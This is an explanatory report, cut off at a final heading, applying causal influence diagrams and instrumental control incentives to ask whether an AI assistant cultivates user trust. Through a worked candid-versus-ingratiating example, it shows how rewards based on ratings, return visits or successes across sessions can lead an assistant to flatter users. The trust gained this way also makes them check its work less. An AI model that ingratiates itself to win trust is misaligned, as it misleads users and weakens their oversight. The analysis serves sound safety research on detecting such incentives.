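# Instrumental control incentives as a test of whether an AI cultivates human trust

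## Trust in an AI system and the diagrams used to analyse it

People who get good help from an AI system usually come to trust it. The trust may be a by-product of the help, or the system may cultivate it because trust serves its objective. Researchers can use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how an agent's decision affects the world and the agent's own utility, to examine formally which of these a given objective rewards.

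Two hypothetical assistants help small firms with their accounts. For a year they give the same answers, and their users trust them equally. One assistant's objective counts only solved tasks, while the other's also gives some credit for the user's trust. The year's record can't be used to tell them apart, because so far the reply that solved the problem has also been the one that won the user's trust. Their incentives differ when the right answer is that the user's own formula is wrong, and so are the figures already sent to the bank. Saying so plainly could reduce the user's trust, which would lower only the second assistant's score.

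This matters more because trust changes how closely people watch. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, argued that trust has to replace supervision in self-directed work teams because managers can no longer observe employees directly. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, applied this point to machines. They noted that trust also lets people replace fixed procedures with general expectations about what the other party can do, so the trusted party gets more discretion as well as less checking. In one of their examples of trust exceeding a system's capability, pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. In another, an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground.

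Those machines had no objective that trust could serve. A system with such an objective benefits when people trust it more than its reliability warrants, and that trust also makes them less likely to run the checks that would reveal the problem. Newer evidence on AI points in the same direction, though less directly. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) lists studies of over-trust in risky financial decisions and in telling enemy combatants from civilians. It also cites simulated flight tasks in which people made more errors with AI recommendations than without them. Such studies count mistakes but do not measure how much less people check as their trust grows.

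### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor it. Lee and See define it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is an intention in the first definition and an attitude in the second, but the two are reasonably compatible if people weigh the attitude against the risk before they become willing to act on it.

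Reliance is a behaviour, such as a physician accepting a medical AI's predictions, an example given in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023). Lee and See describe a chain in which beliefs about a machine shape trust, which is an attitude, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Operators may trust a machine and still not use it, because they have no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on advice from a source they trust less. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study, still a preprint, in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but revised their judgements about as much on the advice of either. How often people follow an assistant's advice is therefore a poor measure of their trust in it.

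Trustworthiness is a property of the trusted party. Mayer and colleagues divide it into ability, integrity and benevolence, where benevolence means wanting to do good to the truster for reasons other than personal gain. In their example, a junior employee might hesitate to confess a mistake to a mentor who has known integrity and excellent ability but no particular attachment to the employee, because the mentor may use the information for the company's benefit at the employee's expense. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) give a simpler definition for AI in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. A system is trustworthy with respect to a "contract", such as being accurate or not discriminating by race, if it is capable of keeping that contract. They deliberately leave out motive because they hold that an automated system has no real intent.

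That omission matters when comparing the two assistants, because they may be equally capable of keeping the contract "solve my tasks". Benevolence comes closer to describing how they differ. But in the model of Mayer and colleagues, *perceived* benevolence produces trust, and a trust-seeking system would have reason to appear benevolent.

Some philosophers object that the idea of trust in AI is confused, because real trust needs a partner with motives and commitments, and we can only rely on a machine, as we rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that, whether or not that argument is right, people do treat AI systems as things they can trust. That is enough here, because the analysis only needs users to have an attitude that changes how they behave, even if the attitude rests on a philosophical mistake.

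### Incidental, cultivated and calibrated trust

Cultivated trust is trust that an AI brings about because the trust helps it achieve its objective. Incidental trust also rises because of what an AI does, but the rise is no part of the AI's reason for acting.

Neither term covers whether the user is right to trust the system. Jacovi and colleagues define trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a user trusts a model because it has an attractive interface. The trust may turn out well, since big budgets tend to produce both attractive interfaces and good models, but it is unwarranted because it would stay the same if the model were made worse. They propose testing for this by measuring trust before and after handicapping or improving the model.

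Trust is warranted when it results from the system's quality, and cultivated when the system chooses its behaviour in order to influence the user's trust, so the same trust can be both. For example, if an assistant tries to be accurate because accuracy wins trust, the trust it gains is cultivated and fully warranted. If users trust a system because of a polished layout that nobody chose for that purpose, their trust is incidental and unwarranted.

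Trust is calibrated when it is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds capability and distrust when it falls short. Overtrust leads people to misuse automation, and distrust leads them to reject automation that would have helped. Lee and See add that trust should be fine-grained. Trust has poor resolution if a large change in capability barely changes it, and poor specificity if a person cannot trust one function of a machine while doubting another. Jacovi and colleagues quote a researcher whose trust in his word processor is very well calibrated. He is sure that it will handle simple documents and just as sure that it will crash on long ones. Calibration compares trust with performance, whatever the reasons for that performance, so the users of both accounting assistants could be perfectly calibrated.

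### Causal influence diagrams

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. No path of arrows leads back to its starting point. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) gives the example of a sprinkler that runs half of the time and a lawn that is healthy 90% of the time when the sprinkler is on and unhealthy 90% of the time when it is off. Seeing healthy grass raises the probability that the sprinkler is on from 0.5 to 0.9, but laying healthy turf by hand leaves it at 0.5. The graph shows this difference with an arrow from sprinkler to grass and none in the other direction.

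A causal influence diagram is a causal graph in which some nodes stand for an agent's decisions and others for its utility. The nodes come in three kinds:

- A *decision node* is a variable that the agent sets.
- A *utility node* holds a number that the agent's objective rewards. No arrows leave it, and if there are several such nodes the agent's total utility is their sum.
- A *chance node* is any other variable. Its value depends on its parents, the nodes with arrows into it, and on luck.

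Arrows into a decision node are *information links*, which show what the agent can observe when it decides. A *policy* is a rule that picks a decision, possibly at random, for each thing the agent might observe. An *optimal policy* is one that maximises expected utility.

Suppose the sprinkler has an owner who gets utility 1 from healthy grass and 0 otherwise. The sprinkler is now a decision node, the grass is a chance node, and an arrow leads from the grass to utility. With no information link, a policy is just a choice between "on", which yields an expected utility of 0.9, and "off", which yields 0.1, so "on" is optimal. In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues use a version in which the owner reads the weather forecast before setting the sprinkler. An information link then runs from the forecast to the sprinkler, and the owner can follow a rule such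 as watering more when the forecast is sunny.

Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people choose well. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use them to predict what a machine-learning system will do once trained to maximise some objective. The decision node represents the system's output, and the utility node represents its reward. Their results assume a known causal structure, and they argue that much of this structure follows from the design of the agent and its objective. That is fair for an arrow into the utility node, since a developer wrote the reward. It is less convincing for an arrow from a reply to a person's trust, which no developer designs and only evidence about people can support.

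### Structural models and nested counterfactuals

A diagram shows which variables affect which, but not by how much. A structural causal influence model adds that information. Everitt and colleagues define it as a tuple $\langle G, \mathcal{E}, F, P \rangle$, where $G$ is the diagram. $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of exogenous variables, one for each node, which stand for everything the model leaves out. $F$ contains a function for every node except the decision, and each function computes the node's value from its parents and its exogenous variable. $P$ gives the probabilities of the exogenous variables, which are independent of one another. All the randomness in the model comes from $\mathcal{E}$, so fixing the values of the exogenous variables and choosing a policy for the decision node determines the value of every node.

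An *intervention*, written $do(X = x)$, replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other function unchanged. For example, laying turf is an intervention on the grass. A subscript marks the result of an intervention, so $X_d$ is the value $X$ would take if the agent's decision were $d$.

A *nested counterfactual* puts one of these inside another. $U_{X_d}$ is the utility that would result if $X$ took the value it has under decision $d$, while the agent's actual decision stayed the same. In symbols, for any setting $\varepsilon$ of the exogenous variables,

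$$U_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = U_x(\varepsilon), \quad \text{where } x = X_d(\varepsilon).$$

Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest imagining an agent with two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through $X$, and the other through every other route. The nested counterfactual changes the first copy and holds the second fixed.

The standard illustration in *Agent Incentives* is a system that recommends posts. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect the number of clicks. In an example with invented numbers, the system shows political posts, the user becomes partisan, and a partisan user clicks on five of them. If the system had shown apolitical posts, the user would have stayed neutral and clicked on four. This is an ordinary counterfactual, in which the posts and the opinions both change. The nested counterfactual keeps the political posts but gives the user the neutral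 opinions that apolitical posts would have left. If such a user clicks on three, the political posts gained two clicks by changing the user's opinions. The instrumental control incentive rests on this kind of comparison. It is present when an optimal agent's expected utility depends on the effect its decision has through a given variable.

Carey acknowledges a weakness in nested counterfactuals. They combine two worlds, one where the decision is what it was and one where it is $d$, and no experiment can observe both at once. His lawn example shows why this can matter. In one model, water helps most lawns and harms the rest, so a lawn that is healthy with the sprinkler on would certainly be unhealthy with it off. In another, some lawns thrive and some die whatever the sprinkler does. With the right proportions, the two models predict the same results for every possible experiment on the sprinkler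 and the grass, but imply different answers about whether a particular healthy lawn needed the water. Critics conclude that such quantities rest on assumptions that no data can check, although analysts can often put bounds on the quantities.

### The two-reply example

The following example avoids that weakness and is simple enough to calculate by hand. A user asks an assistant for help with a piece of work. The assistant can send a candid reply that points out what is wrong, or an ingratiating one that praises the work and fixes less of it.

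| Reply | Probability that the task is solved | Probability that the user is trusting afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Ingratiating | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The user starts out trusting with probability 0.5, and this probability rises whichever reply the assistant sends. It rises more after the reply that solves fewer tasks, which is the opposite of how calibrated trust would behave. The numbers are invented, but their direction is plausible because Everett and colleagues cite a preprint in which people saw sycophantic AI tools as more intelligent and more moral.

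The decision node $D$ is the reply. The chance nodes are $S$, whether the task is solved (1 or 0), and $T$, whether the user is trusting after the exchange (1 or 0). The utility node is $U$. Arrows run from $D$ to $S$ and $T$, and from each of those to $U$. There are no information links, because the assistant observes nothing that would tell one exchange from another. A policy is therefore one of the two replies or a random mixture of them. Trust before the exchange needs no arrow, because the reply cannot change it and the probabilities in the table already allow for it.

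Adding two independent ten-sided dice as exogenous variables turns the diagram into a structural model. The first die determines whether the reply solves the task. A candid reply solves it on a roll of 8 or less, and an ingratiating reply on 7 or less. The second die determines whether the user is trusting, which happens on a roll of 6 or less after a candid reply and 9 or less after an ingratiating one.

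The utility is

$$U = S + wT,$$

that is, 1 for a solved task plus $w$ if the user is trusting. Because the two terms simply add, expected utility depends only on the probability of each outcome taken separately. The same is true of a nested counterfactual that changes the reply's effect on trust alone. Other dice rules that gave the same probabilities would give the same answers, so Carey's untestable assumptions do no work here.

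The example leaves out an arrow from $S$ to $T$ that would exist for real users. Everett and colleagues report that trust in an AI system drops quickly once people see it fail, especially on tasks that look easy. In the example, we can suppose that the user forms a view on reading the reply, before finding out whether the fix works. Trust is also all-or-nothing in the model, whereas real trust comes in degrees and varies from one function to the next.

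The weight $w$ is unspecified. When $w = 0$, the utility is that of the task-only assistant, and the graph has no arrow from $T$ to $U$. When $w$ is positive, the utility is that of the trust-seeking assistant.

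## The instrumental control incentive applied to trust

In the two-reply example, the weight $w$ determines how much the user's trust is worth to the assistant. Under any sensible definition, the assistant should have no incentive to influence trust when $w = 0$, but should have one when it picks a reply because of the trust that reply brings. Researchers developed the current definition in three papers between 2019 and 2021, and the first two help explain its form.

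### How the concept developed

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, began with the variables that an agent would like to control. Imagine that the agent, besides choosing its policy, could also rewrite the rule that determines some variable $X$ from its parents. If the best expected utility it could reach with this extra power is higher than the best it could reach without it, the agent has an *intervention incentive* on $X$. With $g$ standing for the new rule, the condition is

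$$\max_{\pi,\, g} \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_g] > \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_\pi[U].$$

Decision analysts call the size of this improvement the *value of control* of $X$, so an intervention incentive is a positive value of control. Carey gives the example of a player who guesses how an unseen fair coin has landed and scores 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, for an expected score of 0.5. A player who could also set the coin would always turn it heads up, guess heads and score 1, so the value of control is 0.5. But guessing does not affect the coin, so a player who can only guess cannot gain that extra 0.5.

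The main example in the 2019 paper has the same gap. A system recommends how many calories a person should eat, using the step count from a fitness tracker, and its utility is the person's fitness. It has an intervention incentive on the person's physical activity, which its recommendation does not affect, and another on the tracker's firmware, because better firmware would make the step count more accurate and the recommendation better informed. Everitt and colleagues recognised the problem. They took the incentive to suggest an *instrumental goal*, something an agent pursues for the sake of something else, when the variable lies downstream of the decision. They compared an agent with an incentive on any other variable to people who wish that gravity were weaker.

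Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, treated this as a shortcoming. Under the 2019 definition, a chess program has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even when none of its moves could cause that. They replaced this with the *control incentive*, which covers only what the agent's own decision can change. In their example, a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test decides whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer would benefit from curing sick students, but the decision doesn't affect who is sick. It does affect attendance, which affects the results, so the lecturer has a control incentive on attendance but not on illness.

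The older notion is still useful when the diagram may be wrong. The 2019 paper mentions a demonstration that the right sequence of moves can make the Super Mario game run arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to rewrite its own reward. A positive value of control on something the agent supposedly cannot influence shows that the agent would gain from controlling it if the diagram were wrong. The narrower notion is better for predicting how an assistant will affect trust through its ordinary replies.

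In 2021 Everitt and colleagues renamed the control incentive the *instrumental control incentive* and went back to calling the intervention incentive "value of control". They added "instrumental" because an agent can control a variable in two senses. It may affect the variable as a means to utility, or as a side effect of pursuing utility some other way. The instrumental control incentive covers only the first sense. Carey later defined the impact incentive, which covers both.

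### The definition

Let $T$ be the user's trust, $D$ the reply and $U$ the utility. There is an instrumental control incentive on $T$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is some alternative decision $d$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{T_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U].$$

The right-hand side is the agent's expected utility when it follows its policy. The left-hand side is its expected utility in the nested counterfactual where it still follows its policy but the user has the trust that $d$ would have produced. If the two sides are equal for every $d$, the agent would do just as well if its reply affected trust the way any other reply would.

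The condition requires only that the two sides differ, so either can be larger. If the trust produced by the other reply would lower utility, the agent's actual reply is gaining something through trust. If it would raise utility, the agent is giving up some trust to get something else. Both cases count as an incentive, which will matter when $w$ is small.

The condition must also hold for every optimal policy. If even one optimal policy gains and loses nothing through trust, an agent can maximise its utility without using trust.

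When the agent observes something before it decides, both expectations are conditional on what it observed, and the agent can have the incentive in one situation and not in another. Suppose half of an assistant's users are novices and half are experts. Praise raises the probability that a novice trusts the assistant by 0.3 and lowers it by 0.3 for an expert. If utility is $S + wT$ and the assistant cannot tell the two groups apart, the effects cancel and it has no incentive on trust, however large $w$ is. If it can tell them apart and $w$ is positive, it has an incentive with each group. An assistant can therefore acquire an incentive to influence trust by learning more about its users, with no change to its objective.

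The published versions differ in one detail. Carey and colleagues require "an alternative decision" $d$ for each optimal policy, whereas the 2021 formula leaves unclear whether the same $d$ must work for all of them. This matters only when several policies tie for best.

### Trust as a mediator

Statisticians who study *causal mediation* divide the effect of a treatment on an outcome into the part that runs through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that doesn't. In the lecture example, putting the lecture online may change test results by changing attendance, and it may also change them for students whose attendance stays the same. To isolate the effect through attendance, we imagine that the lecture stays offline but attendance becomes what it would have been had the lecture gone online. The causality researcher Judea Pearl calls the resulting change in test results the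 *natural indirect effect*.

An instrumental control incentive on trust amounts to a natural indirect effect of the reply on utility, with trust as the mediator. According to Carey and colleagues, the incentive exists exactly when, under every optimal policy, some alternative decision has a nonzero *average* indirect effect in some situation the agent might observe. The assistant in the example of novices and experts above had no such incentive because it could not tell the two groups apart, so the effects of praise cancelled on average even though praise affected every individual's trust.

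Mediation also explains why the size of the trust gain is a poor guide to the incentive. A reply can greatly raise trust but have no indirect effect on utility if nothing the agent's objective rewards depends on trust. If much of what it rewards does depend on trust, even a small change in trust can have a large indirect effect.

### The graphical test and its proof

Often an analyst knows which variables affect which but has no numbers. Everitt and colleagues proved that the diagram alone can then settle part of the question. A diagram with a single decision is compatible with an instrumental control incentive on $T$ if and only if it contains a directed path

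$$D \dashrightarrow T \dashrightarrow U,$$

where each dashed arrow stands for a chain of one or more arrows. "Compatible" means that at least one structural model with that diagram has the incentive. The proof has two halves.

The first half shows that without such a path there is no incentive in any model. If the path is missing, then either no chain of arrows leads from the reply to trust, or none leads from trust to utility. In the first case, trust has the same value whatever the reply, so $T_d = T$ and replacing $T$ with $T_d$ leaves utility unchanged. In the second case, utility is the same whatever value trust takes. Either way, $U_{T_d}(\varepsilon) = U(\varepsilon)$ for every setting $\varepsilon$ of the exogenous variables, so the averages are equal.

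This argument doesn't assume that the policy is optimal, so it gives a stronger guarantee than the definition requires. If the diagram is right, the effect of an assistant's replies on trust adds nothing to the value of its utility node, even if the assistant is half-trained and chooses badly.

The second half shows that if there is a path, at least one model has the incentive. In the model the proof constructs, every variable on the path takes the value 0 or 1 and copies the variable before it, and every variable off the path is 0. For trust, this means the user trusts the assistant exactly when $D = 1$, and the utility is 1 exactly when the user trusts the assistant. The only optimal policy is $D = 1$, which yields a utility of 1. If the assistant still chooses $D = 1$ but the user has the trust that $D = 0$ would have produced, the utility falls to 0. The two sides of the definition differ,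 so the incentive is present.

The same construction shows how the incentive differs from value of control. The assistant already gets the highest possible utility, so it would gain nothing from setting trust directly. Its value of control over trust is therefore zero, even though all of its utility comes through trust. Conversely, a variable such as the user's past experience with other software may affect trust, and the assistant would gain if that experience had been better, but no reply can change it. The assistant has positive value of control over that variable but no instrumental control incentive.

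The test can rule out an incentive to control trust, but Carey acknowledges that when a path exists, it doesn't show whether the incentive is present or how strong it is. He also acknowledges that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the diagram permits one. He suggests that a proof might resemble the known result that variables with a suitable connection in a causal graph are statistically dependent in almost every model of that graph. The two-reply example slightly supports this guess, because once the path exists, only an exact coincidence in the numbers removes the incentive.

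Users form their trust over many exchanges, but the definition covers only one decision. An analyst can treat the assistant's policy for the whole conversation as that decision. If each reply is a separate decision instead, the incentive at one can depend on the others. Carey illustrates this with a two-digit combination lock that opens on 9 and 9. Someone who has set the first digit to 9 has an incentive to control the second, but someone who has set it to 8 does not, because the lock will stay shut. He shows that the test can still rule out incentives in such cases if the analyst treats every decision except one as a chance node. If no path from the remaining decision runs through trust, there is no incentive on trust at that decision, whatever policy the agent follows at the others. Such a path may be harder to avoid in a long conversation, because it can run through later replies if the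 assistant sees how much the user trusts it and adapts.

### The two-reply example

The candid reply solves the task with probability 0.8 and leaves the user trusting with probability 0.6, against 0.7 and 0.9 for the ingratiating one. Because utility is $S + wT$, replacing the trust from the actual reply with the trust from reply $d$ changes expected utility by

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{T_d}] - \mathbb{E}[U] = w\,\big(\Pr(T_d = 1) - \Pr(T = 1)\big).$$

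With $w = 0$, the candid reply is best, with a utility of 0.80 against 0.70 for the ingratiating one. It also raises the probability that the user trusts the AI from 0.5 to 0.6. If we keep the candid reply but raise that probability to 0.9, as the ingratiating reply would have done, the utility is still 0.80. There is therefore no instrumental control incentive on trust, and the rise to 0.6 is a side effect of the help. The graphical test gives the same result, because with $w = 0$ no arrow leads from trust to utility.

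With $w = 0.5$, the candid reply yields $0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 1.10$ and the ingratiating reply yields $0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 1.15$, so the assistant prefers the ingratiating reply. If that reply had only the candid reply's effect on trust, it would yield $0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 1.00$. Its additional effect on trust therefore adds 0.15, which more than offsets the 0.10 the assistant loses by solving fewer tasks. An assistant with direct control over trust would make the user trusting for certain and send the candid reply, for a utility of 1.30. This assistant chooses ingratiation only because its replies are its one means of influencing trust.

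With $w = 0.2$, the candid reply again scores higher, with $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.92$ against $0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.88$. The incentive remains, because the candid reply would yield $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.98$ if it came with the ingratiating reply's trust. The assistant gives up 0.06 from trust to gain 0.10 from solved tasks.

| $w$ | Candid reply | Ingratiating reply | Best reply | Best reply with the other reply's trust | Incentive on trust |
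|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Candid | 0.80 | No |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.88 | Candid | 0.98 | Yes |
| 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Either | 1.10 if candid, 0.90 if ingratiating | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.15 | Ingratiating | 1.00 | Yes |

The assistant switches replies where their utilities are equal, at $0.8 + 0.6w = 0.7 + 0.9w$, or $w = 1/3$. There, both replies are optimal, and so is any random mixture of them. The incentive is present on the wording of Carey and colleagues, because no policy can produce a trust level of both 0.6 and 0.9, so at least one reply always offers a different level from the policy's own. The incentive would be absent if a single $d$ had to work for every optimal policy, because setting trust to either reply's level changes nothing for an assistant that already gives that reply.

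The incentive appears as soon as $w$ is above zero, but the behaviour changes only at 1/3. Between those values, the assistant sends the same reply as one that cares only about the task, and its users end up trusting it just as much. The trust-seeking accounting assistant described at the start of the report was in this position for a year. So an instrumental control incentive does not by itself show that an assistant has cultivated its users' trust. At $w = 0.2$ the assistant chose the reply that wins *less* trust, so it would be odd to claim that it chose that reply for the trust. Whether an assistant chose a reply partly for the trust is a question of intention, which requires a further definition.

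The example can also be changed so that the path exists without an incentive. Suppose both replies left the user trusting with probability 0.9. The path from reply through trust to utility would still be there, and for any positive $w$ the assistant would benefit from the rise in trust from 0.5 to 0.9. But both replies would produce the same trust, so the two sides of the definition would be equal and there would be no incentive. Suppose the assistant could also send nothing, which solves no tasks and leaves trust at 0.5. There would then be an incentive, because keeping the candid reply but setting trust to the level that silence would leave lowers utility from $0.8 + 0.9w$ to $0.8 + 0.5w$. The assistant would still send the candid reply. Whether there is an incentive therefore depends on which options the analyst puts in the model, including those the assistant would never take.

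### How the drawing of the diagram affects the result

The graphical test takes the diagram as given, but someone has to choose the nodes and arrows. Suppose that an analyst draws the two-reply example with a single node, "help", in place of separate nodes for the solved task and the user's trust. This node has four possible values, one for each combination of solved or unsolved and trusting or not. The diagram is now

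$$D \to \text{help} \to U.$$

Nothing in the diagram is false, and the assistant behaves as before. At $w = 0.5$ it still sends the ingratiating reply for a utility of 1.15, of which 0.45 comes from trust. An analyst who applies the test finds an instrumental control incentive on "help", which sounds like what a developer would want. The analyst cannot see the path through trust because the diagram has no node for it. This could easily happen in practice, since a developer may well record "helpfulness" as a single score that combines whether the advice worked with how the user felt about it.

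Leaving out an arrow can also hide the incentive. Everitt and colleagues compare two diagrams of the same situation, and Carey's thesis adds numbers to them. In a version of the example about trust, the decision $D$ is 1 for an ingratiating reply and 0 for a candid one, and the user trusts the assistant exactly when the reply is ingratiating, so $T = D$. Utility is $U = T + D$ in the first model and $U = 2D$ in the second. Under any policy, the frequency of each reply, level of trust and utility is the same in both models. The ingratiating reply is optimal in both and yields 2. But if that reply came with the trust that a candid reply produces, $T = 0$, the utility would be 1 in the first model and still 2 in the second, so only the first has an instrumental control incentive on trust.

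To distinguish these models, an experimenter would have to change the user's trust while keeping the reply the same, and varying only the replies would not be enough. A diagram that fits all the data on an assistant's behaviour may therefore still give the wrong answer about its incentives. Reading the reward function is enough to identify the incentive when a developer has written trust into the reward directly, but not when the reward depends on what a person does, because the arrow missing from the diagram may be the effect of trust on that person's behaviour.

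A harder problem is deciding what counts as the agent. Carey discusses an example, which he credits to Paul Christiano, of a *Q-learner*, a system that learns to estimate the reward each action will bring in each state and then picks the action with the highest estimate. An analyst can treat the whole system as an agent that maximises reward. The action then affects the reward through the next state, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the next state. But the analyst can also treat only the part that picks the action as the agent. Its utility is then the estimate, which depends only on the current state and the action. The effect on the next state becomes a side effect and the incentive disappears, although the physical system is identical.

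In the two-reply example, suppose that an assistant has learned from experience, with $w = 0.5$, that candid replies are worth 1.10 and ingratiating ones 1.15. It now looks up these two numbers and sends the reply with the higher one. If the diagram contains only the lookup, the utility depends only on the reply, so no path runs through trust and the test finds no incentive to control it. Yet the assistant sends the ingratiating reply because trust increased utility during training. Carey warns that in such a case a harmful influence may still be "finely-tuned to the agent's objective". An analyst can guard against this by adding the process that produced the numbers to the diagram. Carey mentions work on more principled ways of identifying which variables are decisions, but he notes that these still depend on which variables the analyst treats as physical and which as mechanisms.

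Carey and colleagues caution that finding no incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as its proxy. Suppose that the assistant's utility rewards solved tasks and how pleasant the user finds the reply, but not trust, and that users trust the assistant exactly when they find its reply pleasant. No arrow leads from trust to utility, so there is no instrumental control incentive on trust, but there is one on pleasantness. If pleasantness has a weight of 0.5, the assistant sends the ingratiating reply and the user is trusting with probability 0.9, just as if trust had been the target. The extra trust is incidental by the definitions used here, but the user is no better protected from it. To rule out the behaviour as well as the incentive, an analyst would also have to test the variables that rise and fall with trust.

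## Which training objectives make trust a means to reward

In the two-reply example, the weight $w$ puts the user's trust directly into the assistant's utility. A developer has little reason to write such a term into a reward. But trust can earn reward indirectly, even if nobody intends it, when the developer rewards something that depends on trust, such as a high rating or a return visit.

### Four objectives

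The diagrams below all have an arrow from the reply $D$ to the user's trust $T$, because an assistant's replies affect how much people trust it. The path test is whether a chain of arrows continues from $T$ to the utility $U$.

Suppose an assistant writes code for a single request, and a program runs the code against tests and gives a reward of 1 if the code passes. Arrows lead from $D$ to the solved task $S$ and from $S$ to $U$. No arrow leaves $T$, so the path test rules out an incentive to control trust. This holds only if the program grades the reply itself, before any user decides whether to act on it, and later requests do not affect the reward.

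If the reward is the user's own rating, the diagram needs a node $R$ for the rating and an arrow from $R$ to $U$. A solved task raises the rating, and so may the reply's tone. Trust affects the rating if users who trust the assistant more give the same reply a higher mark. That is plausible when people rate advice before finding out whether it works, because they have little else to go on. The path is then

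$$D \to T \to R \to U,$$

and the developer chose only its last arrow. If trust made no difference to ratings, this path would disappear, though ratings could still reward flattery that people simply enjoy.

A company may instead reward *retention*, meaning that users come back. If $V$ is a return visit, the path is $D \to T \to V \to U$. People also return for reasons other than trust, such as habit, a last answer that worked, or an employer that pays for the product. Where an employer provides only one assistant, staff may return whether or not they trust it, which makes the arrow from $T$ to $V$ weak.

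The path is easiest to overlook when the reward counts only solved tasks but adds them up over many sessions. Users who trust an assistant may hand it more of their work. With subscripts for the sessions, and $N_2$ for the number of tasks the user brings to the second one, the path is

$$D_1 \to T_1 \to N_2 \to S_2 \to U.$$

A developer could read this reward function from end to end and find nothing in it about the user's opinion.

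In the two-reply example, suppose that a wary user brings one task to the second session and a trusting user brings two. The assistant answers all of these tasks candidly and solves each with probability 0.8. The expected number of solved tasks over both sessions is $0.8 + 0.8 \times 1.6 = 2.08$ if the first reply is candid and $0.7 + 0.8 \times 1.9 = 2.22$ if it is ingratiating, so the ingratiating reply gives the higher total. A trusting user's extra task adds 0.8 to the expected total, which has the same effect as setting $w = 0.8$. The assistant would choose the ingratiating reply even if trusting users brought only 0.42 more tasks on average.

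The result depends on rewarding the total number of successes. If the developer instead rewarded the share of tasks solved, an assistant that always replied candidly would have an expected reward of 0.8 however much the user trusted it, and an ingratiating first reply would lower that reward. The diagram would still contain a path through trust, but the assistant would have no incentive to influence trust.

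| What earns reward | Path through trust | Claim about people | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked score, one exchange | None | Replies affect trust | Grade the reply itself and ignore later requests |
| User's rating | Reply → trust → rating → reward | Trusting users rate the same reply higher | Count ratings |
| Return visits | Reply → trust → return → reward | Trusting users come back more | Count returns |
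| Successes over many sessions | Reply → trust → tasks delegated → tasks solved → reward | Trusting users delegate more | Add up successes across sessions |

### Repeated sessions and memory

For two sessions, we solved the second first and then worked out what trust was worth in the first. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) describes a general version of this method. Its opening example is a consumer who lives for two periods and carries over only savings, so an analyst can work out the consumer's spending in the second period and then choose how much to save in the first. Trust corresponds to savings here, since the assistant can give up some success in the first session to have more trust in the second.

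Their models also include a discount factor, a number that sets how much a later reward counts today. If the second session counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the first, trust has a weight of $0.8\gamma$, and the assistant sends the ingratiating reply only if $\gamma$ is above 0.42. At $\gamma = 0$, the objective reduces to a checked score for one exchange, and the incentive disappears.

Everitt and colleagues note that an analyst who treats the policy for all sessions as a single decision can't tell which reply has the incentive. In the two-session example, only the first reply has it, because no reward depends on the user's trust after the second reply.

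If the analyst instead unrolls the diagram into one decision per session and holds the other replies fixed, the incentive can depend on those replies, as it did with the combination lock. If the assistant were going to refuse every task in the second session, extra tasks would earn nothing, and there would be no incentive on trust at the first reply. Carey therefore grades incentives by how many policies they hold under. An incentive may be present under every policy for the agent's other decisions, under every optimal policy, under at least one optimal policy, or under at least one policy. Each grade implies the next. In the example, the incentive on trust is present under every optimal policy, since the assistant answers candidly in the second session under all of them, but it is absent under the policy of refusing every task in that session.

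The incentive also grows with competence. If the assistant solved the later tasks only a quarter of the time, the weight on trust would be 0.25 and the candid first reply would again earn more reward. So an assistant could switch to ingratiation just by getting better at the work that trust brings in.

Everitt and colleagues point out that holding everything else fixed is less reasonable when other parties adapt. Users do adapt. Someone who notices that an assistant praises everything may stop taking its praise as a good sign, and the 0.9 figure for trust after an ingratiating reply would then fall as the assistant used that reply more. A diagram that treats trust as a chance node with a fixed rule omits this adaptation, and may overstate what prolonged flattery would gain.

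The user remembers earlier sessions, so trust carries over and the path exists even if the assistant forgets each conversation. If the assistant also has memory, the diagram gains information links from earlier sessions to later replies, and the assistant can learn which users respond to praise. In the earlier example of novices and experts, where the effects of praise had cancelled out, this information was enough to create an incentive.

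Memory also creates a path in which a reply affects the user's trust, trust affects what the assistant records about the user, and that record affects a later reply and its reward. This path exists even if trusting users bring no extra work. It creates no incentive if only solved tasks are rewarded and candid replies solve the most tasks for every user, because the assistant then has no use for the recorded information. If ratings are rewarded, the assistant may gain by making a user more trusting now so that it can send a different kind of reply later.

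### Whether training credits the path

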